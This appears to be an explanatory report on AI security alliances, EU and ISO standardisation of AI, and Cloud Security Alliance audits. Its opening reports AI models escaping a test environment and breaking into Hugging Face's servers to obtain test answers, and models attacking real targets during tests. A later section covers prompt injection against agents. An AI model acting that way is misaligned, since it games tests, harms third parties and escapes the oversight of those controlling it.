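### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA, the leading AI chipmaker, moved much faster when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026. Six days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that Hugging Face fought off the attack with a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained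 parameters anyone can download and run) because safety filters made the closed American models less useful.

The Trump administration was then considering whether to restrict access to such models, and the incident gave NVIDIA a strong example for its argument that defenders needed both open and closed ones. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues more generally that defenders can inspect an open system, adapt it to their needs, and run it on machines they control, and that they keep their defences when a supplier changes a product or refuses a request.

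Gene Moody of Action1, a software company, objected that anyone with enough skill can remove the safety controls from an open model running on their own hardware. Hugging Face's experience supports both sides, because a model without restrictive filters helped a defender but could help an attacker in the same way. NVIDIA's answer was to combine openness with safeguards, testing and rules against misuse, but safeguards inside a downloaded model work only if users leave them in place.

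NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells the chips that organisations need to run open models on their own machines. Companies that mainly sell access to closed models have less to gain. This does not make the security argument wrong, but it means the Alliance began with a position on business models, and full vendor neutrality would include neutrality between those too.

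Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did not join at the launch. Muncaster found no clear explanation. All three had helped found CoSAI alongside NVIDIA, so they were evidently willing to work with NVIDIA elsewhere. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the security software company Exabeam, said the major model developers needed to take part and the industry needed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority.

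Their absence matters most for the Alliance's first proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Organisations would use SAFE to report AI security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses in confidence. The Alliance would analyse the reports, warn anyone affected, look for controls that keep failing, and base its recommendations on this evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting.

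A system like this could correct one weakness of expert rankings such as OWASP's, because public databases miss many incidents. It would work best if the companies with the most revealing incidents took part. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a member, though OpenAI's models caused the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that three of its models had attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Companies will report more if they can do so privately, but outsiders will then find it harder to check whether the reports justify the recommendations.

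The five companies published SAFE on 4 August, eight days after the Alliance was announced. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented it as a draft for open discussion. Anyone could comment on GitHub, but the five companies had already chosen the design. By then more than 120 organisations had joined the Alliance, up from a founding group that SiliconANGLE put at about two dozen and Muncaster at nearly 40. Members included BlackRock, Capital One and Visa, so the Alliance had large buyers of security products as well as sellers.

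Members also brought finished software. Microsoft contributed PyRIT, a toolkit for finding weaknesses in AI systems, and Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing permission rules. Palo Alto Networks and Okta also offered tools. Free code is more immediately useful to a defender than a white paper. It can also lead users to the contributor's paid products, particularly if the code works best with them.

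On 2 September the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the organisations involved called the foundation a neutral home. OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*.

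After the move, NVIDIA no longer hosts the project it started, but it is harder to tell who now makes the decisions for SAFE. On its website, the Alliance invites companies, researchers and governments to join, contribute tools and help shape guidance for regulators, but the site does not set out a charter, a board, voting rules or fees. A company thinking of joining CoSAI, by contrast, can look up who will approve a paper and by what majority.

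The new host had also taken a side in the argument over open models. It was a founding member of the Alliance, and on launch day it published the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). It may well treat NVIDIA and its rivals evenly, but a company that thinks some powerful models should stay closed has less reason to regard it as neutral.

### A forum for the leading developers

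The Frontier Model Forum has a much smaller membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this non-profit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its founders limited membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Members also had to show a commitment to safety and agree to take part in joint work. So a security company, hospital or university cannot join on expertise alone.

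The Forum publishes free briefs and technical reports with guidance on questions such as how to test a model for dangerous capabilities and when a test result should trigger stronger safeguards. It also supports outside research through a fund.

Members of a small consortium can share information that would be dangerous to publish. Suppose one developer finds a way to make its model give detailed help with a biological weapon, and suspects that the same method works on other companies' models. It could not safely describe the method on a public mailing list, and most of CoSAI's members would have no use for it. But it could tell a handful of other developers, within the limits of competition law, and they could test and fix their own models. These companies also have direct experience of training such models, which few outsiders can match.

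The same restriction keeps out people who might disagree with every member. If the leading developers set a threshold for dangerous capabilities that suits their current products, no customer or independent scientist can vote against it. Outsiders can criticise the published report, but usually after the members have settled its main points. The Forum's reports are therefore better evidence of what leading developers can agree to do than of what would be enough to protect the public.

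### How a company's draft becomes a shared one

Companies often bring a consortium material they have already written. CoSAI's charter allowed for this from the start. It described Google's Secure AI Framework as separate from the coalition but let Google contribute parts of it.

In 2025 Google contributed the data behind the framework's risk map, which shows where risks arise as a company builds and runs an AI system and which controls apply. The coalition now develops the map as the CoSAI Risk Map. Its licences let anyone copy and change the material, including for commercial use. CoSAI requires contributors to sign an agreement so that their work can later go to a body such as ISO. Under its rules, contributors also promise not to enforce patents against users of their contributions.

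Google gave others permission to use its work but did not have to give up its own framework. Google employee LaBianca co-chairs the board that approves CoSAI's official publications. Other members can now rewrite the map, but they start from Google's categories, which gives Google the first drafter's advantage that Kris Shrishak described. Other members have followed Google's example, including Cisco, which donated Project CodeGuard in February 2026, according to CoSAI's *News & Blogs*.

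In a larger transfer, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation is a new fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The transfer changed who owns the official project. Anyone could already copy the code, because MCP was open source. The fund's board controls the budget and decides which projects to accept, but MCP's maintainers, including engineers from Anthropic, kept control of its technical direction.

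This arrangement protects other companies if Anthropic's interests change, because Anthropic can no longer close the official project or change its terms on its own. Because the maintainers are independent, the fund's paying members also don't vote on each technical change. But Anthropic still benefits from having gone first, since thousands of tools already follow its design. A rival that prefers another approach must persuade the maintainers to change that design or ask its customers to rebuild their connections. Everyone who uses MCP is also exposed to the weaknesses that CoSAI traced to the original design.

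The third transfer was of Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), a specification for checking an agent's actions before it takes them. In April 2026, the CSAI Foundation, which the Cloud Security Alliance created to work on AI security and safety, took over stewardship of AARM. *Cloud Security Alliance launches AI risk initiative* (Williams, 2026) reports that AARM came with support from Vanta, a compliance software company and corporate member of the alliance. AARM's founder, Herman Errico, still leads its development as chair of the working group.

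Stewardship makes the foundation responsible for maintaining and publishing the specification, but does not necessarily give it ownership of the text or the name. The foundation made a similar arrangement for a second specification, the Agentic Trust Framework, whose founder, Josh Woodruff, also stayed in charge. Keeping the founders makes sense, because they know the work best and a specification without an active editor soon becomes useless. However, the founders will also help judge proposals to change their own original design choices. Vanta may benefit too, since it sells software that helps companies show they meet security requirements, and a specification backed by the Cloud Security Alliance could become one of those requirements.

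AARM addresses many of the same topics as the Agent Control Standard, which OWASP's GenAI Security Project accepted later in the year. Zenity employees coordinated that standard, and Vanta supported AARM. Each specification now has a host that presents it as open to the whole industry. A company that builds agent software must still decide which to support first, and its choice will affect how much work each supplier has to do.

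## How formal standards bodies reach consensus and how their texts gain legal force

A specification such as AARM spreads only when companies decide to build it into their products, but a government can attach legal consequences to a standard from ISO, IEC or the European bodies. Countries cast the final votes in these bodies, and a text often takes years to reach that stage.

### From working draft to international standard

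ISO has one member per country, the national standards body, such as BSI in the United Kingdom or DIN in Germany. IEC works in much the same way, and companies cannot join either organization. An engineer who wants to help write an AI standard applies to the national body, which may appoint the engineer to an international working group. Under the ISO/IEC rules, these experts act in a personal capacity, so they do not formally represent their country or employer.

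ISO and IEC write most of their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. A new standard normally goes through five stages:

1. A national body or a committee proposes the project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and several must offer experts.
2. A working group writes a working draft and revises it until its experts broadly agree.
3. The subcommittee's national members comment on a committee draft.
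4. All national members vote on a draft international standard, usually over twelve weeks, and send comments with their votes.
5. National members vote on the final text. They can accept or reject it but can no longer rewrite it. ISO and IEC can skip this vote if the draft passed the previous one and needs no technical changes.

In both votes, at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Abstentions do not count. If only participating members vote, the second rule is stricter, so a draft needs three-quarters of their votes.

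Most of the bargaining takes place between the votes. A national body sends its comments in a table that gives the clause, the objection and its preferred wording, and the working group records how it dealt with each comment. ISO and IEC disregard a vote against a draft if it comes without technical reasons.

Arguments over a draft standard are often about a single verb. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a draft says that a provider "should" log every tool its AI agent uses, a company that keeps no such logs can still claim to follow the standard. If one national body persuaded the others to change "should" to "shall", the company would have to keep the logs to make that claim.

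The formal bodies keep unfinished texts confidential, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). People who want to read a draft before the public stage have to join a committee or ask their national body. OWASP and CoSAI, by contrast, draft on public websites.

### How Europe counts the votes

CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that write the AI Act's standards, follow a similar process. A working group of their joint AI committee, JTC 21, prepares the draft. During the enquiry stage, which normally lasts twelve weeks, national bodies put the draft out for public comment in their own countries and vote on it. The working group then deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the resulting text.

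Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, a European standard needs votes in favour from at least 55% of the national members that vote, and the members in favour must represent at least 65% of the population of all the countries that vote. Abstentions are left out of both calculations.

Suppose the national bodies of all 27 EU countries vote on a draft, and only those of Germany, France and Italy oppose it. The draft gets 24 of 27 votes, or 89%, and easily passes the first test. But those three countries have about 210 million of the EU's 450 million people, so the supporters represent only about 53% of the population, and the draft fails the second test. Conversely, the first test stops a few large countries from outvoting many small ones.

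A CEN or CENELEC vote matters more to each country than an ISO vote does. National bodies can choose whether to adopt an international standard, but CEN and CENELEC members must publish every European standard as a national one and withdraw any conflicting national standard, even if they voted against the European one.

Organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers or environmental interests have no vote. CEN-CENELEC (2026) told its committee officers in January that recognised groups of this kind can send experts to any working group and comment during the enquiry and the formal vote.

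The European and international processes also overlap. Under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, one body can lead a project while both vote on it. ETUC's newsletter gives the example of a standard on logging in AI systems, which ISO leads and JTC 21 also needs for the AI Act. ISO registered the draft in September 2025, but national bodies could not start voting until 18 November because the draft first had to be translated. The vote took another three months.

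### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets them.

A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy, set objectives and assign responsibilities. The company then assesses the risks of its AI systems and chooses controls to reduce them. It separately assesses how each system could affect individuals, groups and society. It must also make sure its staff are competent, keep records, carry out internal audits and correct whatever goes wrong.

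An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, documentation and suppliers. A company does not have to use them all, but it must explain in a "statement of applicability" why it included or left out each one.

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a maximum error rate or forbid any particular use. One company could let its AI purchasing agent approve payments and another could refuse, and both could follow the standard if they had assessed the risks and kept to their own decisions. This flexibility lets a hospital, a bank or a software firm in any country use the standard, but it also makes compliance weak evidence that any one product is safe.

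The European Commission wanted something other than ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. Article 17 of the Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to run a quality management system. *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, the Commission's question-and-answer page, says that the standard's goals and definitions do not match this duty.

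ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty. That effect can be good or bad, and an organisation usually judges it against its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. If a company's screening software wrongly rejects some older applicants, this might be only a small risk to the company's objectives, because there are plenty of other candidates and few people sue. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if the company loses little.

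ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 also have different aims. The standard helps an organisation to manage AI responsibly across its business, whereas Article 17 is meant to ensure that each high-risk system a provider puts on the market complies with the AI Act. The aims overlap, since the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 also looks at people outside the company, and a provider could reuse much of that work. But a company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 without having a strategy for complying with the Act, and such a strategy is the first item on Article 17's list.

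### From a request to a legal presumption

Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set out essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission described how this works for AI in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman.

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which lists the legal requirements that need standards and sets a deadline. It sent its first request for the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the Act was final, and amended the request in 2025. It covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management.

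JTC 21 then writes the drafts. Seven Commission officials are registered with the committee as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is applied. They attend meetings, explain the law and review drafts, but they neither write the text nor vote.

Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law. Bisconti and Galisai call this mapping "a contract with the presumption of conformity", because a vague mapping would leave companies and regulators arguing about which duties the standard covers. They write that independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. For the AI Act, however, the Commission decided to rely on its own staff. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in a full-scale exercise, and the Commission concluded that it had the expertise for the final assessment.

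Once CEN and CENELEC have approved a standard, the Commission assesses whether it meets the request and gives the level of protection the law requires. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the *Official Journal of the European Union*, where the EU publishes its laws. A company that follows the cited standard then has the presumption of conformity, so a regulator who thinks its product breaks a requirement the standard covers has to prove it.

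A company can still comply with the Act in another way, but it then has to show that its own method is good enough. For a small firm without a legal department, that can make a voluntary standard close to compulsory.

The Commission's power over a standard's content is mostly the power to reject it. It told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with the technical substance as long as the text meets the legal requirements. It can refuse to cite a standard, and if a member state or the European Parliament later objects to a cited one, it can restrict or withdraw the citation. After a refusal, the experts would have to return to the draft while companies waited. The Commission says its observers help to avoid such delays by finding problems early. When it relied on outside consultants, standards in many fields often reached it with faults that prevented citation.

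### Two rulings that made standards part of EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union has twice had to decide the legal status of these privately written texts. In the first case, James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone that contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building was damaged. The company sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone.

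In October 2016 the Court ruled that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, so the Court can interpret it. Private organisations write such standards, but the Court pointed out that the Commission requests them, monitors the work in detail and decides whether to cite them. The ruling did not make the standard compulsory, and the Irish courts did not have to use it to settle the contract dispute between the two companies.

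After the ruling, the Commission revised its template for requests, wrote guidance for the officials who assess standards, and moved citations to the part of the *Official Journal* reserved for legislation. It also became more involved in drafting; for example, it has seven observers in JTC 21.

In the second case, Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish non-profit, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused because the texts were protected by copyright. In March 2024 the Court annulled that refusal. It reasoned that people must be able to read the law that applies to them, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards.

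That ruling weakens the business model of bodies that earn part of their income from selling standards, though it did not decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright. Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, argues that the same principles of openness should apply to how standards are written, including minutes, working documents and the names of experts' employers. The ruling supports that argument by treating standards as law, but it dealt with finished texts, and a right to read those does not automatically include a right to read the minutes of the meetings that produced them.

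### EN 18286, the first standard to complete the journey

JTC 21 developed EN 18286, a quality management standard for companies that provide AI systems, to address Article 17. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard applies in any sector and covers governance, documentation and control over an AI system throughout its life.

The working group agreed unanimously on a draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025. The enquiry opened later that month and closed on 22 January 2026. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, records that the formal vote closed on 11 June. CEN-CENELEC announced its publication at the end of July and called it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

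It did not yet give a presumption of conformity, because the Commission had not cited it. The Commission did so in the autumn. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new digital rules, reports that Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 made the standard applicable on 14 October 2026, exactly a year after the working group agreed on its draft.

It is less clear how far the presumption extends to Article 17. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which do not include quality management. A later amendment to the Act refers more broadly to standards that give a presumption for its "requirements or obligations". Complying with EN 18286 is good evidence that a company meets Article 17, because the Commission requested the standard for that purpose and then cited it. A company that wants to rely on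 the formal presumption should still check the wording of the decision.

EN 18286 is also only one part of the set. A provider can use it to organise its testing, records and responsibilities, but needs other standards for managing risks or checking for bias. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed the status of the main drafts in July.

| Subject | Draft | Position in July 2026 |
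|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Approved and awaiting publication |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry open until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry open until 30 July |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry open until 20 August |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |

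By late October, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The JTC 21 committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, but most of the published ones do not serve as harmonised standards for the Act.

The largest AI models have no harmonised standards. The Act allows them, but by October the Commission had not requested any. The Commission instead refers developers of general-purpose models to a code of practice, and following that code gives no presumption of conformity.

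### Missed deadlines and a shorter procedure

The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies faced legal duties without the standards meant to explain how to meet them.

Some of the delay arises because AI is hard to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a standard needs a test that independent laboratories can repeat with much the same result, but an AI model can give different answers to the same question. Its behaviour also changes when the developer updates it or its data changes. A general standard cannot set one pass mark for every use, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. They suggest that general standards define methods and records, and that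 each sector add its own thresholds. They also propose testing whether a measured property, such as accuracy, stays within an agreed range, rather than whether the model gives identical answers each time.

This approach makes sense for a technology that keeps changing, but a company could follow the general standard perfectly and still not know whether its error rate was low enough until the standard for its sector appeared.

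CEN and CENELEC tried to make up time in the autumn of 2025. In September their technical boards, which oversee the whole programme of work, stopped JTC 21 from starting projects that the Commission had not requested. At a meeting on 14–16 October they agreed two exceptional measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* and meant to make the standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and any draft that passed its enquiry could be published without a formal vote.

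*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members feared the measures would undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The drafts concerned trustworthiness, data and bias, the subjects on which agreement had proved hardest. A small group can settle such disputes faster, partly because it has fewer members who might disagree.

CEN and CENELEC replied that the full working groups would still see and comment on each draft, and that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. According to ETUC's newsletter, the chair of JTC 21 also drew up a plan to carry out the decision while taking account of the experts' concerns.

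This reply addresses the concern about the small drafting group better than the concern about the missing vote. If a draft skips the formal vote, JTC 21 leaves the enquiry comments for the next version of the standard. Suppose a consumer group finds a loophole in the bias standard during the enquiry. The national bodies could reject the whole draft, but if they approved it, the loophole would go into the published text, and the Commission would have to decide whether to cite the standard anyway. The consumer group would also lose its second chance to comment.

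The national bodies approved EN 18286 in a formal vote rather than skipping that step, and Danish Standards reported that a draft on computer vision would also go to a second vote. The formal vote on EN 18286 ended twenty weeks after the enquiry closed, so skipping it could have saved roughly twenty weeks at most. That would have been a modest gain when the delay already exceeded a year, and it would have meant giving up the chance to correct the text.

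The full set of standards looks unlikely to meet the end-of-2026 target in any case. The drafts on bias and data were not due to start their enquiries until September, so a normal twelve-week enquiry would run until late November or December, and the Commission's final assessment would come after that.

### The law waits for the standards

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the law's timetable in its Digital Omnibus on AI. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains that the proposal originally tied the rules for high-risk systems to the standards. Once the Commission confirmed that standards or other suitable tools were available, the rules would apply six months later to systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and twelve months later to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. If no such tools became available, the rules would still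 apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Businesses disagreed about the link. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted it because its members would depend on the standards. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, preferred the two fixed dates. The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about any delay, and non-governmental organisations that answered the Commission's consultation disputed the need for one.

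The European Parliament and the Council chose the fixed dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 8 July, applies the rules from 2 December 2027 to the first group of systems and from 2 August 2028 to the second. Its reasons for the change include late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

Fixed dates give companies that dislike the law less reason to prolong the argument over the standards. Under the original plan, slow work in JTC 21 could have further delayed the law's application. The committee's delays have already helped to postpone the rules by sixteen months for systems used in recruitment and similar areas, and by a year for AI in regulated products.

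The Act could legally have applied without the standards. A company could have documented its own methods, and the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. But the lack of standards would have been expensive, particularly for small firms. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs.

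The delay behind that saving also makes people affected by high-risk systems wait longer for the Act's protection. For some systems, the wait will be even longer, because a provider that puts a system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

### ETSI's faster route

ETSI, the third recognised European standards body, published EN 304 223 in January 2026, well before JTC 21's cybersecurity draft reached the end of its enquiry. The standard sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems under 13 principles, which range from secure design to the secure disposal of old models and data. For example, developers must assess threats to a system, protect its training data, keep track of its components, test it before release and monitor it afterwards.

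ETSI based its European standard on a code of practice for AI cybersecurity that the British government published in January 2025. It turned the code into a technical specification within a few months, then revised the specification and put it through the national approval needed for a European standard. The British government therefore had the advantage of writing the first draft, as Google did with CoSAI's risk map.

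ETSI also differs from CEN and CENELEC in letting companies, universities, public agencies and other organisations join directly, including from outside Europe. These members can send their own staff to its committees. When members vote on a technical specification, the weight of each vote depends on the member's financial contribution, which rises with its turnover. Large companies therefore have more formal power than they do on CoSAI's governing board, where every sponsor has one vote. For a full European standard, however, national standards bodies make the final decision, with votes weighted by country.

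All of ETSI's published standards are free. Its national members can read every draft, and so can the European Commission, CEN and CENELEC through accounts on its website. ETSI reported that none of them needed to formally request a draft in 2025.

EN 304 223 does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission sent its request for standards to CEN and CENELEC, and the matching standard will be JTC 21's prEN 18282. ETUC's newsletter reported in November 2025 that this draft had already gone to the Commission for a preview. If the draft's enquiry lasted the usual twelve weeks, it opened in early May 2026. A company can use ETSI's text to secure an AI system now, for free, but it will have to check its work against prEN 18282 before it can claim the presumption of conformity.

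## How controls become audits and certificates

A company that follows a standard can check its own work, but its customers may want somebody else to check it too. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit with corporate members that is best known for its guidance on cloud computing, runs every step from the text of a control to a public listing. Its working groups write the controls. Companies answer a questionnaire about them, outside auditors examine some of those companies, and CSA publishes the results in its STAR Registry, a website that buyers can search. (STAR stands for Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk.)

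### Dividing the work between developer, builder and customer

CSA publishes its controls for AI as the AI Controls Matrix. The first edition, from 2025, had 243 control objectives in 18 domains, such as application security, model security and auditing. The current version has 247, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). The matrix includes CSA's older controls for cloud services, so it covers data centres, encryption keys and staff laptops as well as AI models. Model security is the only entirely new domain. It has 13 controls, including some for protecting a model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

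CSA divides the duties among five roles: the model provider, the application provider, the AI customer, the cloud provider, and the provider of services that link models to applications. For the purchasing agent, the model provider trained the language model, the application provider built the agent, and the AI customer is the company that uses the agent to handle invoices.

The same control can require different checks at model providers, application providers and customers. For example, every organisation has to verify that it complies with the laws and contracts that apply to it. The Cloud Security Alliance wants auditors to examine training data contracts and safeguards against bias at a model provider, and duties such as the licence terms of the underlying model at an application provider. At a customer, it wants them to read the company's rules for using AI and its contracts with AI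 suppliers, including the liability terms.

Some duties connect the roles. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance advises application providers to tell customers what minimum security an application has and how to verify it. But the provider cannot control everything the customer does. Even if the supplier of the hijacked purchasing agent had passed an audit, the attack would still have worked because the customer had given the agent too much access.

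### Self-assessment, software scoring and outside audit

A company that wants a listing in STAR for AI, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) assurance programme for AI services, starts with CSA's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which has 320 questions about the controls. The programme level determines what happens to the answers. CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the current levels. CSA launched an earlier form of Level 2 in November 2025.

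| Listing | What the company submits | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | Answers to the questionnaire | No outside auditor |
| Level 1, "Valid-AI-ted" | The same answers | CSA's AI software scores them |
| Level 2, first version | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and scored answers | A certification body audits the management system; software scores the answers |
| Level 2 certification, current | An ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate, or both, extended to CSA's controls | An accredited certification body |
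| Level 2 attestation, current | A SOC 2 report extended to CSA's controls | An accounting or assessment firm |

ISO/IEC 27001 is the general standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 is an American type of report in which accountants give an opinion on a service company's controls.

The scoring software scores the answers on how complete and clear they are and whether they show mature governance. The Cloud Security Alliance charges $595 for this service, or nothing for corporate members, and allows up to ten attempts in a year with detailed feedback on each. The feedback helps a company that has good controls but described them badly. But the software scores the company's description of its systems without inspecting them, so another company could use the feedback to improve its wording without changing its controls.

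### One control from start to finish

The full text of control AIS-11 is "Establish security boundaries for agents." Suppose a software company sells a purchasing agent and wants a Level 2 listing under the current rules.

The company first has to set the agent's boundaries. It might let the agent read invoices, write to suppliers and propose payments, but require a person to approve any payment above €1,000. It then enforces the limit in the payment system, where the model cannot change it.

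In the questionnaire, the company answers "yes" to having such boundaries, explains how they work, and states which settings the customer controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allowed a "yes" for a control with minor gaps if the company recorded the gaps, with a plan and a date for closing them.

The evidence would include the agent's list of permissions, the settings of the payment system, and logs of what the agent did. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) set out what the auditor does with it:

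1. Ask for a list of the agent's roles, the actions it may take and the programs it may call, and confirm that the company has approved it.
2. Verify that technical barriers enforce the list.
3. Review the protections against users who try to reprogram the agent through their messages.
4. Search the logs for forbidden actions or tools, and confirm that the company investigated any it found.
5. Find out whether people can override the agent or must confirm its actions in sensitive areas.
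6. Check that the company has used past violations to improve the boundaries.

In the second step, the auditor could ask an engineer to have the agent attempt a €5,000 payment, then check that the payment system refuses it. The guidelines let the auditor choose the method. They also set no limit on payments, so a company that let its agent spend up to €1 million without approval could pass the same test if that boundary was documented and worked.

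If the company passes the whole audit, its registry entry gains a Level 2 listing. A buyer would still have to ask the company what payment limit it set and what the auditor tested.

Other controls are harder to audit. AIS-15, for example, requires mechanisms that let a model clearly distinguish a user's instructions from data and from the developer's instructions. That would stop prompt injection if it worked perfectly, but David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone can make a model do this reliably. CSA has the auditor list the application's AI features, check the list against marketing material and release notes for omissions, and then inspect a sample for safeguards such as markers around the user's text and separate storage for the developer's instructions. Finding these safeguards shows that the company has taken sensible precautions, but an attacker may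 still find wording that gets past them. An auditor can give much firmer assurance about the payment limit, because it does not depend on how the model interprets its input.

### The first Level 2 listings

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced on 20 November 2025 that Microsoft and Zendesk, a customer service software company, were the first companies to reach Level 2. BriefGlance, a business news site, reported in *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* (2026) that the security company Andesite AI became the third on 28 January 2026. Three companies in ten weeks is a slow start, though an ISO/IEC 42001 audit takes time and CSA has since opened more routes.

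Zendesk's path shows how little extra auditing the first version of Level 2 required. Zendesk announced its ISO 42001 certificate in September (Moissinac, 2025, *Zendesk achieves ISO 42001 certification*). The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Zendesk* dates the certificate entry to 22 October and the scored questionnaire to 18 November. CSA announced the Level 2 award two days later. An outside body had audited Zendesk's management system, but Zendesk answered the questions on CSA's controls itself, and software scored the answers.

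According to Bregkou's comparison, ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 current controls, partly covers 97 and omits five. Even if an ISO auditor had tested everything the two documents share, 102 controls would have depended at least partly on the company's own account.

Zendesk nevertheless told customers that Level 2 requires a "comprehensive, independent third-party audit" of AI security, governance and risk management controls. That description fits the current routes to Level 2 much better than the route Zendesk used. Microsoft was more exact in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Om_Vaiti, 2025), which describes the award as pairing ISO/IEC 42001 certification with CSA's "transparency artifacts".

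The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) called the 2025 arrangement an initial version and promised to strengthen it. *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing* now directs Level 2 applicants to an accredited certification body or assessment firm that extends its audit to CSA's controls. This is an improvement, but the level's name has not changed. In November 2026, Zendesk's entry still had the Level 2 heading, and a smaller label, "ValidAIted AI CAIQ + ISO/IEC 42001", identified the older route. The company's questionnaire was a year old and used the previous version of the questions. A buyer comparing two Level 2 companies therefore has to check the route and the date as well as the level.

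SecurityBrief UK reported that the registry also lists AI agents certified to AIUC-1, a separate standard. Bregkou counts 104 of CSA's controls that AIUC-1 does not cover at all. By design, AIUC-1 leaves 97 of those, on subjects such as physical security and staffing, to other certificates.

### Who checks the auditors

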